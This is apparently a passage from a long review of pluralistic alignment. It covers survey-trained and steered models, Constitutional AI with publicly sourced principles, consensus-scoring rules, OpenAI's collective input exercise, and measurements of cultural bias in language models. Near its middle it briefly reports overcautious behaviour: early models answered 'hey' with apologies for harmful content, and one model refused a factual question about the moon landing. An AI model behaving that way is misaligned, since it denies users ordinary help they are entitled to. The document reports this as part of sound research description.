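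Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as related to pluralistic alignment but distinct from it. A chatbot could predict its regular users' preferences almost perfectly and still misrepresent the population, because people who never use it contribute no data.

### Learning from a group's survey answers

Developers have less to infer about a group's preferences when its opinions are already on record. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no alignment method designed to make a model match a population's answers, and suggested training on survey data. Wu and Bodhwani list some methods that do this, including SubPOP. These methods train a model to predict the share of a group that chooses each answer, instead of only the most popular answer. Group Preference Optimization (2023) adds a module that predicts a group's preferences from a few examples. PlurVA-LLM adjusts to a stated country and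 covers Chinese, Indonesian and Sri Lankan settings.

Survey-trained models learn from real people in identified groups, which most of the reward-model experiments lack, but those people were answering multiple-choice questions. A developer who knows how many Indonesians call religion important still doesn't know how many would want a chatbot to mention it after a death. Sorensen and colleagues also thought it unclear how well such training would carry over to new subjects.

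### Steering a finished model

A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and specify a perspective when someone uses it, most simply by adding an instruction such as "answer as a devout Catholic". This takes almost no effort and works with any chatbot, but Halpern and colleagues' paper on calibrated reward models cites evidence that the results are often inconsistent or stereotyped.

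Modular Pluralism consults several smaller models instead, each trained on text from a different community, and a main model combines what they write. Ethos asks one model to play several characters. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, change the model's internal activity while it writes. They start with a list of 31 values, including tradition, fairness, honour and karma. For each value, they compare the model's internal activity on text that expresses it and text that doesn't, which gives a direction v. If h is the model's internal state at some point while writing, the system replaces it with

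h + λv

where λ sets the strength of the push. For each prompt, a separate program selects the six most relevant values. The steered model writes one comment for each, and a main model summarises them, follows the one that fits a requested value, or combines them into a predicted distribution of opinion.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on VITAL, a set of health questions on which people's values differ. The table shows the percentage of the relevant values that appeared in the final replies of three of the seven main models.

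| Main model | No steering | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

VISPA did best with five of the seven models, and Ethos with the other two. Modular Pluralism covered fewer values than the unmodified model for six of the seven. On a set of general questions, VISPA also predicted the split in opinion more accurately than the other two methods, but it was no better than Ethos at following a requested value.

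The opinion predictions were compared with real survey answers, some from different countries. The coverage scores are weaker evidence about culture because a program decided whether each value was present. Steering towards "karma" produces whatever the model associates with karma, and a reply can count as including the value without sounding right to anyone who believes in it.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer specify how strongly a reply should express each value. It also builds value profiles of people or groups and uses them to steer a model's predictions of survey answers. Profiles based on religion raised the accuracy of one model, Phi-4, from 44.5% to 57.4% on OpinionQA, which compares predictions with real respondents' answers to opinion polls, but only from the United States. When the researchers asked for several values at once, the one they requested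 most strongly tended to dominate, so a user who wanted some reverence and a lot of plain speaking might get only the plain speaking.

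## Can the public choose the principles instead of ranking answers?

Developers can ask people what rules a model should follow instead of inferring their preferences from the replies they choose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list of principles more easily than crowdworkers' unexplained choices. But people disagree about rules too, and someone or something still has to apply them to each reply.

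### How a written principle steers training

Researchers at Anthropic introduced **Constitutional AI** in 2022. The "constitution" is a list of principles in ordinary language, and a model applies them in two stages.

First, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. Suppose its answer to the grieving user is, "God needed your mother in heaven." Under a principle against assuming a user's beliefs, the criticism might be that the user never mentioned God, and the rewritten answer might be, "I'm so sorry. Would you like to tell me about her?" Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

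Next, the model generates two answers to each prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers then run RLHF using the grader's choices instead of human comparisons about harm, though people still compare answers for helpfulness.

*C3AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution moves the aggregation problem from answers to principles. Someone still has to combine people's conflicting views about principles and decide what happens when two principles conflict.

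### What 1,000 Americans proposed

Anthropic's staff wrote the first constitution for its chatbot, Claude. In 2023, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs public consultations on AI, to collect principles from the public. CIP thought democratic oversight would be easier with written principles than with older training methods. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting model in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public.

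A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because participants in a pilot had submitted off-topic statements. The researchers thought this screening would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT.

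The screening was stricter than that comparison suggests, and many people who had only heard of ChatGPT would have failed it. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding any. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but these totals imply 38. Some of the figures may predate the removal of invalid participants.)

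The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements on its own, using criteria agreed in advance, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution could not fulfil. It rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of doing so. That decision was technically sensible, but it also removed an opinion about whether a chatbot should inform on its users.

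### Finding agreement across groups

The researchers then needed a rule for choosing among the 275 statements. Polis estimates how people would have voted on statements they didn't see, places people with similar votes near one another, and divides them into groups. It found two groups here, with 708 and 386 people before the researchers cleaned the data.

The selection rule, **group-aware consensus**, favours statements that every group tends to support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the calculation. For each group, the program estimates the chance that a member agrees:

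(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. The added numbers make a group's estimate one-half when nobody in it has voted, and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme result.

The following case is hypothetical.

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 of 100 agree | 3 of 10 agree | 75% | 0.79 × 0.33 = 0.26 |
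| 2 | 65 of 100 agree | 7 of 10 agree | 65% | 0.65 × 0.67 = 0.43 |

A simple count of votes would put statement 1 first, but group-aware consensus ranks statement 2 higher. This partly answers the complaint in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the process is a kind of majority rule, because a small group united against a statement can keep it out.

However, the software has to identify that minority as a group. Suppose a tenth of participants are devout and all of them reject the statement "The AI should never be the first to mention religion", while everyone else accepts it. If the software divides people into two groups by their views on free speech, and a tenth of each group is devout, the statement scores about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it puts the devout participants in their own group, the score is close to zero.

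In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise Polis for relying on a single division of this kind. They propose dividing participants by whether they approve of each of the other statements, calculating a score for each division, and averaging the scores. In tests on real votes, their measures changed less than the Polis measure when votes were missing. That matters here because each participant voted on only about an eighth of the statements.

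Averaging could still hide the devout minority's objection. If devout people disagreed with everyone else on only five of the 275 statements, even a strong objection would affect only five of the scores in the average.

The product rule can also give a small group a lot of influence. Blair and colleagues consider groups of 70 and 30 people and two statements that each have 60 supporters. In each group, 60% of people support the first statement, which scores 0.36. All 30 people in the smaller group support the second, but only 30 of the 70 in the larger group do, and it scores 0.43. The second statement therefore ranks higher, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it.

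Remesh, a similar platform, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, like the worst-off rule for choosing a policy. It would choose the first statement, whose lowest rate is 0.60, over the second, whose lowest rate is 0.43.

### From votes to a constitution

Huang and colleagues broke the statements into separate ideas and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95, the number in Anthropic's constitution. They matched the number because they had not changed the training algorithm and thought a constitution of similar length was more likely to work. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, roughly what a statement would get if 85% of each group supported it.

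Chance may have decided some cases near that cut-off. If the votes had been spread evenly across the 275 statements, each would have received about 140, about 50 of them from the smaller group. A statement with 85% support in both groups would then have a margin of error of about ±0.11.

Some statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because few people in either group liked them. Others divided the groups. Under one of these statements, the AI would put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and under another it would put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. The constitution included neither, so it did not settle that conflict.

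The researchers next merged statements with similar meanings and reworded them as instructions for the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging prevented an idea from gaining influence just because several people had submitted it separately. But Anthropic says it isn't sure this was the right choice, since keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. Its own constitution repeats ideas and contains the word "harmless" six times.

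About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, accessibility and the needs of disabled people. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what a good response should do rather than what it should avoid.

### How the public's model compared

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the prompts and the human feedback on helpfulness. They call the two models Public and Standard. American raters chatted with pairs of models and chose the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair. The ratings below use the same kind of scale as Arena's, with the existing model Claude Instant 1.2 set at zero.

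| Measure | Public | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The helpfulness ratings are too close to tell the models apart. The Standard model's 22-point lead in harmlessness means it should win about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this difference barely significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference. The paper also labels the score "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it is slightly uncertain which model is less harmful.

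The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The Public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, especially on disability. The public's principle about disabled people may explain the disability result, but the researchers did not test this by retraining the model without the principle.

When the Public model answered questions from American opinion polls, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative than the Standard model's for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion. A public that wants an impartial chatbot may therefore get one whose answers are less like its own. That isn't necessarily a failure, since people can hold strong views and still not want a chatbot to share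 them.

The Public model was more forthcoming on questions with a factual answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. Such examples fit the public's emphasis on objectivity, but the researchers wrote some of the prompts to bring out differences between the models.

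None of these tests measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts about harm, although some of the public principles had little to do with harm. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake. A model can't learn much from a principle about clear explanations if few of the prompts call for an explanation. The raters who compared the finished models came from Surge AI rather than from the 1,002 participants, so the results don't show whether the participants liked the model trained on their principles.

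### Drafting statements that a group can share

Polis participants can vote on a statement but can't negotiate its wording. A language model can help with that step.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which helps small groups write a shared statement. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticise the chosen draft, and the language model revises it. In experiments with several thousand people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

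A group arguing about the grieving user might begin with "comfort people through their faith" and "keep religion out of it". After criticism, the machine might offer "Follow the user's lead, and mention faith only if the user does." Both sides may accept this rule although neither proposed it. They may also accept a vaguer sentence, such as "Be sensitive to the user's beliefs", because each side reads it differently. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether the two sides have compromised or have only approved an ambiguous sentence.

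Generative social choice, which Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces a set of statements instead of looking for one that suits everybody. If 100 people give their opinions and the set contains five statements, each statement represents 20 people. A language model searches for a statement that 20 people would rate highly, assigns it to them, and repeats the search with the people who remain. If 60 people share a secular view and 40 a devout one, the secular view gets three statements and the devout view two.

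If the language model can find the best statements and predict people's ratings accurately, the method guarantees that no 20 people would all rate another statement higher than any of them rates their own assigned statement. Real models only approximate these abilities, so developers have to check the results with people.

A proportional set of statements can contain conflicts that must be resolved before it can serve as a constitution. If one statement favors offering religious comfort and another favors avoiding it, a grader can't apply both to a single reply. The set suits a model that presents several perspectives or lets the user choose one. For a single default reply, someone still has to decide between the conflicting statements.

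### OpenAI asks people to rank answers first

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. In 2025, it tested those rules by asking people to rank answers, then used the rankings to propose changes to the text.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, three of which OpenAI had generated to cover different opinions. They also explained their rankings, in their own language if they preferred, and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

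OpenAI then gave a reasoning model the Model Spec and had it rank the same responses. Its rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, which leaves much open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the rules.

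OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and tested whether the wording brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response when there are many participants.

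OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals. The company says it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. According to a news report by LLMBase, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company accepted a change on political content for broad audiences but did not accept proposals on political content tailored to particular people or on erotica for adults.

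OpenAI had reason to hesitate in both cases. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so nothing led them to consider how targeted political persuasion might affect an election. OpenAI also notes that they judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. These are good reasons to ask people again with more information. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their minds.

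### The rules in force in 2026

Some public input has made it into the rules that companies now use. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle about disability rights from the collective constitution project. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains its reasoning. The announcement mentioned advice from outside experts but not a public vote.

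OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that many changes to the Model Spec have come from public input, including feedback forms, published criticism and organised consultations. Any employee can propose a change, but a group drawn from across the company approves the final text, and the public has no vote.

The public also has less influence over the rules that users can't override. The Model Spec ranks these hard rules above defaults, such as tone, which users can change. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt public proposals about higher-ranked rules.

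### Agreeing on a principle but not on a reply

Participants in the American project agreed with one another on most statements. For the typical statement, the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" differed by about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this suggests that public participation might transcend partisan divisions.

People who accept the same principle can want different replies. Almost everyone would accept "Choose the response that is most respectful", but a devout user may think a respectful condolence should mention God, and a secular user may think it shouldn't. Both would vote for the principle, so the vote would not reveal their disagreement.

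Principles can conflict with each other. Under one public principle, the model should give information that reflects all sides of a situation. Under another, it should not endorse misinformation or expand on conspiracy theories. If a user asks whether the moon landing was faked, the first principle could favour presenting the doubters' case and the second could favour correcting them. Participants voted on each principle separately and did not say which should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

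They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, letting them deliberate, and collecting principles at several levels of detail. OpenAI puts sample prompts and replies in the Model Spec for a similar reason. In one example, being non-judgmental means helping a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first demanding an ethical justification. Someone who liked the principle might well object to the example. Examples are therefore useful for finding disagreements, but for the same reason, fewer people will probably agree on a more specific constitution.

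Asking people about specific cases as well as principles would show where their judgments conflict with the principles they choose. OpenAI has released its participants' rankings and criteria as a dataset called CoVal, which it offers for examining trade-offs between values rather than as a set of correct answers.

### Small samples and the final say

A constitution from 1,002 Americans doesn't represent Brazilians or Indians, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that it does. They ask developers to name the public they consult, so that people elsewhere can run the same process and get different principles. That is reasonable for a national chatbot, but a company with one model for the whole world would still have to combine the national constitutions or choose between them.

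OpenAI's sample was more international but had fewer people per country. If a third of the 1,000 participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had an average of about 37 each. Even a random sample of 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and the samples were unlikely to be random in many countries because participants had to read English. The exercise can reveal problems that many people notice, but it can't establish what the public in Kenya or Japan wants.

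Asking more people would not settle who decides how the system should behave. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for human judgments. People can extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise authority over what the system does. Only the last role requires a developer to act on judgments it disagrees with. Coyne argues that this authority requires a random or representative group and, probably, the developer's consent to be bound by the group's decisions.

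OpenAI treated its participants' views as evidence, since its staff could overrule them. The American project came closer to giving participants authority, because the researchers let the votes determine most of the constitution. But the model was an experiment, and Anthropic had not promised to release it.

Even there, the developers made important choices outside the constitution. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" by apologising for inappropriate and harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training. Participants had not voted on this weighting, and few could have been expected to, but it changed the models' behaviour more obviously than most of the principles did.

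A company could reasonably refuse to let 1,000 people abolish a safeguard against weapons, but it could promise in advance to accept their decision on some defaults and publish its reasons whenever it rejects a proposal on anything else. Bachmann and colleagues go further and want the public to help decide how the process works, including how much weight each group should have. This could perhaps be done through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would have to choose the council's members, but the public could see who they were and dispute the choice.

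## Do trained models reflect the cultures they are meant to serve?

Language models tend to answer survey questions more like people in the United States than like people in Nigeria, Jordan or China. Fine-tuning often widens this gap, but how much human feedback contributes is less clear, because most of the change seems to happen before preference training starts. Survey answers are also an unreliable measure, since reordering the options can shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

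### Three kinds of evidence

The most common method is to ask a model questions from an international survey and compare its answers with people's. Many researchers use the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers religion, family, politics and trust. They can record the probability that the model gives each option, collect many answers and count them, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these methods measure different things. A model could answer "very important" 90% of the time and still estimate that 60% of people would choose that answer.

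Researchers can also ask open-ended questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and have a judge classify the replies. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the judge is usually another model, which also makes errors.

Finally, members of a culture can rate a model's replies. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses CARE, a collection of such ratings for replies to culturally relevant questions in several languages. Only this method can show whether a condolence message would comfort the people it is meant for. But it is slow and expensive, and most published results come from the other two methods.

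### How far apart are two sets of answers?

To compare a model's answers with a population's, researchers need a measure of distance. **Total variation distance** adds up the differences between the two shares for each option and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) is the share of people who choose option y, and Q(y) is the share of the model's answers that are y. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the model gives only answers that nobody in the population gave.

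In Wu and Bodhwani's earlier example, where a model swaps the rates of two equal-sized groups, 80% and 20%, the distance for each group is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. Across the whole population, the people and the model both split 50–50, so the distance is 0.

A model's answers can also be close to a population's overall and still omit an opinion that some people hold. Suppose people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers. A model that splits 70%, 30% and 0% is only 0.1 away, yet it never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that splits 60%, 25% and 15% is also 0.1 away, but it gives all three answers.

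Total variation ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country calls religion "very important", a model that always answers "rather important" and one that always answers "not at all important" are both at a distance of 1 from the country's answers. **Wasserstein distance** counts how many steps a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the country's, so on a four-point scale it gives 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Many papers instead use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also ignores order. It compares each set of answers with the average of the two.

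### What surveys of models have found

OpinionQA, a 2023 test by Santurkar and colleagues, compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. According to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), models tuned on human feedback leaned left in this test and poorly reflected some groups, including people aged 65 and over. However, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that two of the generally liberal models gave conservative answers on religion.

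GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, contains 2,556 questions from international surveys. The original study tested only a Claude model and found that its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which every tested model fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of Inglehart and Welzel's map. Nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues compared also fell there.

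In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the models' answers with those of people in 13 countries. When the prompts were in English and mentioned no country, the models' answers differed from people's by an average of 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

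Those figures look worse than they are because one answer can't match a divided population, and the researchers collected 21,008 answers, which works out at one per question for each country and prompt. If a country splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, even the best single answer is 0.4 away from the actual split. Changes in the gap are therefore informative, but its size means little.

### Before and after training

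Researchers compare versions of the same model from before and after each stage of training to find out where its leanings came from, because the finished model's answers don't show this.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, did this with nine models of about 7 billion parameters: two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and the chat models that developers built from them. They used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in seven countries answered. The table shows, in percentage points of similarity, how much closer each version of Llama 2 was to American opinion than to opinion in three other countries.

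| Compared with | Base Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Every base model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, while every chat model agreed more with Americans. Agreement with Germans and Australians relative to Americans did not change significantly between the base and chat models.

Ryan and colleagues also tested how well models understand different dialects. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word, and had the models guess from the hints. Base models guessed correctly about 5% to 8% of the time, whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. After training on example answers, one Mistral model improved by 29 percentage points on American English, 20 on Nigerian English and 15 on Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects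 grew from about 1 point to as much as 17, and preference training added little.

Fine-tuning helped everyone, but it helped Americans most. This inequality may have existed before fine-tuning, because a base model that can hardly play the game would do too poorly to show it. Pretraining on mostly American text might have made the base models better at American English, and fine-tuning might only have revealed this.

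The study also does not isolate the influence of human raters. GPT-4 supplied the preference judgments for three of the four chat models. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human comparisons, but Meta never released the version from before that stage, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of those comparisons from that of the example answers it was also trained on.

One result suggests that a reward model's cultural preferences do not always carry over to the model it trains. Ryan and colleagues had the reward model for a chatbot called Starling score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries, and its ranking closely matched a 2017 poll of Americans' views of foreign countries. Yet Starling's own ranking hardly resembled its reward model's. It was much closer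 to the base model's, so Starling's preferences on this subject came mainly from pretraining, presumably because few questions of this kind came up during training with the reward model.

Ziaei looked at the spread of answers rather than the average. Each model received a description of about 60 words of a real World Values Survey respondent, covering age, sex, country, religion and general values, and had to predict that person's answers. The test used six questions and 12 countries. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do, and 0 means they all answer alike.

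The next table follows Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turned it into Tülu 3. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Version | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 0.86 | 0.49 |
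| After training on checkable tasks | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The first stage, training on example answers, reduced the spread, and did so much more for countries outside the West. Preference training restored a little of it. Accuracy barely changed, at 50.3% for the base model and 51.2% after the first stage. Part of the drop in spread may come from the prompts, since Ziaei gave the base model a text to complete and the later versions a chat. In the Qwen 3.5 9B model, however, the gap between Western and other countries was small at every stage.

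In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models themselves, so they could change one thing at a time. Throughout training, they gave the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics from PRISM and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

Training on example answers had a fast, strong effect on the stance models took. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, the share of its replies on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of model-written examples, the share that were supportive rose by 15 points. Each shift was toward the majority stance in the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, although nobody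 had chosen either dataset for its stance on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard preference datasets, one of them Anthropic's human comparisons, and report "minimal to no" change in values. That is somewhat too strong, because with the other dataset one training method raised supportive replies on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had moved replies on immigration. But they explain convincingly that the effects are usually small because, in most pairs, the chosen and rejected replies take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. When they built pairs with opposite positions, DPO raised supportive replies on immigration by 53 points, while PPO hardly changed them because it penalizes drifting from the starting model.

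This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that ordinary candidate responses rarely differ in the values they express. The before-and-after studies are therefore good evidence that post-training changes the values in a model's answers, but weak evidence that the main cause is the culture of the people comparing responses.

Fine-tuning also affects different models differently. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models prioritize a culture's norms or a person's own preferences. Fine-tuning moved Llama towards personal preferences, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms.

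### When the format changes the answer

All these survey results depend on a model's answers reflecting something stable. Khan and colleagues tested this on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

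The models also compared 600 pairs of job cover letters, with the two letters in each pair expressing opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating moved the average preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Survey format affects people's answers too, and Khan and colleagues compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with the shifts that the same format changes would cause in people. Even so, a researcher can't say which country a model resembles if reversing the order of the options changes the answer.

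Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns other researchers' claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The original study made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so all 11 countries scored the same. The ranking therefore depended on the form of the question. The model could still be biased, since its training may simply have rewarded the reply "no preference".

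Matching a culture on one subject, such as individualism, is also weak evidence that a model matches it on others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from only one or two of them. They did little better than chance, whether they used people's scores or models'.

Before-and-after studies partly avoid these problems because they can ask a model the same questions in the same format before and after training. This doesn't help if training has changed how the model reacts to the format. For example, a chat model may have learned to prefer the middle option without any change in its replies to ordinary users.

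Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run cultural tests publish their plans in advance and have others try to break their results. Other researchers have changed the test questions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns WVS items into concrete dilemmas, so that a question about the importance of religion becomes a choice between two workplace policies. For most of the values, a person's survey answers predicted their choices in the dilemmas. *PLURAL* (2026), which trains models on preferences derived from a survey, tests them with 900 open-ended dilemmas from a separate cultural framework, on which a model that had only memorised the survey would gain little.

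### Caricature and flattening

The simplest way to make a model represent a country is to name the country in the prompt, but the model may then exaggerate whatever is distinctive about that country.

Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another say yes when asked whether religion is very important. A model that is told a person's nationality and always gives that country's most common answer will say yes for everyone in the first country and no for everyone in the second. This exaggerates the difference between the countries from 10 percentage points to 100, which is **caricature**. It also leaves out the large minority within each country, which is **flattening**.

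Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured the differences between countries directly, testing four open models on the WVS and a personality questionnaire. For each question, they averaged all the countries' answers, calculated how far each country was from that average, and divided the result for simulated people by the result for real ones. A ratio of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones.

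| What the prompt contained | Difference between countries, compared with real people |
|---|---|
| Nationality only | 184–501% |
| A short invented persona, expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| A detailed persona | 14–59% |

Adding personal detail to the personas reduced the differences between countries instead of exaggerating them. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly a result of their method. They drew the detailed personas' traits from the same list for every country, so an invented Kenyan and an invented German could have much the same beliefs and habits. Yet the detailed personas usually did best on the standard measures of distance, which are calculated separately for each country and can miss the loss of differences between countries.

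A score near 100% doesn't mean a model is accurate. The 99% came from a small Gemma model whose answers were still far from those of real people in each country. The measure also ignores the direction of differences between countries, so a model that swapped Kenya's answers with Germany's could get a perfect score.

Other studies also found flattening. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar answers for different countries, near the middle of almost every scale. In Ziaei's test, training Tülu 3 on World Values Survey answers made it the most accurate model, at 57.9%, but reduced the spread of its answers for Nigeria to 11% of the real spread.

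A model that has to make one best guess about each person inevitably loses some of the spread in opinions, because sixty words can't determine what anyone thinks. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would keep only about 31% of the real spread on average. Nigeria's figure of 11% is well below that, while the figures for the Western countries are 70% to 87%.

One question asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 simulated people. In Kenya, the real average was 3.44. The model's prediction would badly mislead a charity planning a campaign against domestic violence, but few people would want a chatbot to endorse violence as often as some population does. A model can describe a country's opinions accurately without adopting them, so a researcher needs to specify whether a test measures how well the model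 describes those opinions or how far it shares them.

### What would show that a model is faithful?

A change in a model's answers when someone names a country is not evidence that they have become more accurate. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing the model's distance from real people before and after:

improvement = distance without the country − distance with the country

Wedgwood and colleagues calculated this for four kinds of prompt. Positive numbers mean the answers moved closer to those of people in the country.

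| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "The user is from this country" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "Predict how a person from this country would answer" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

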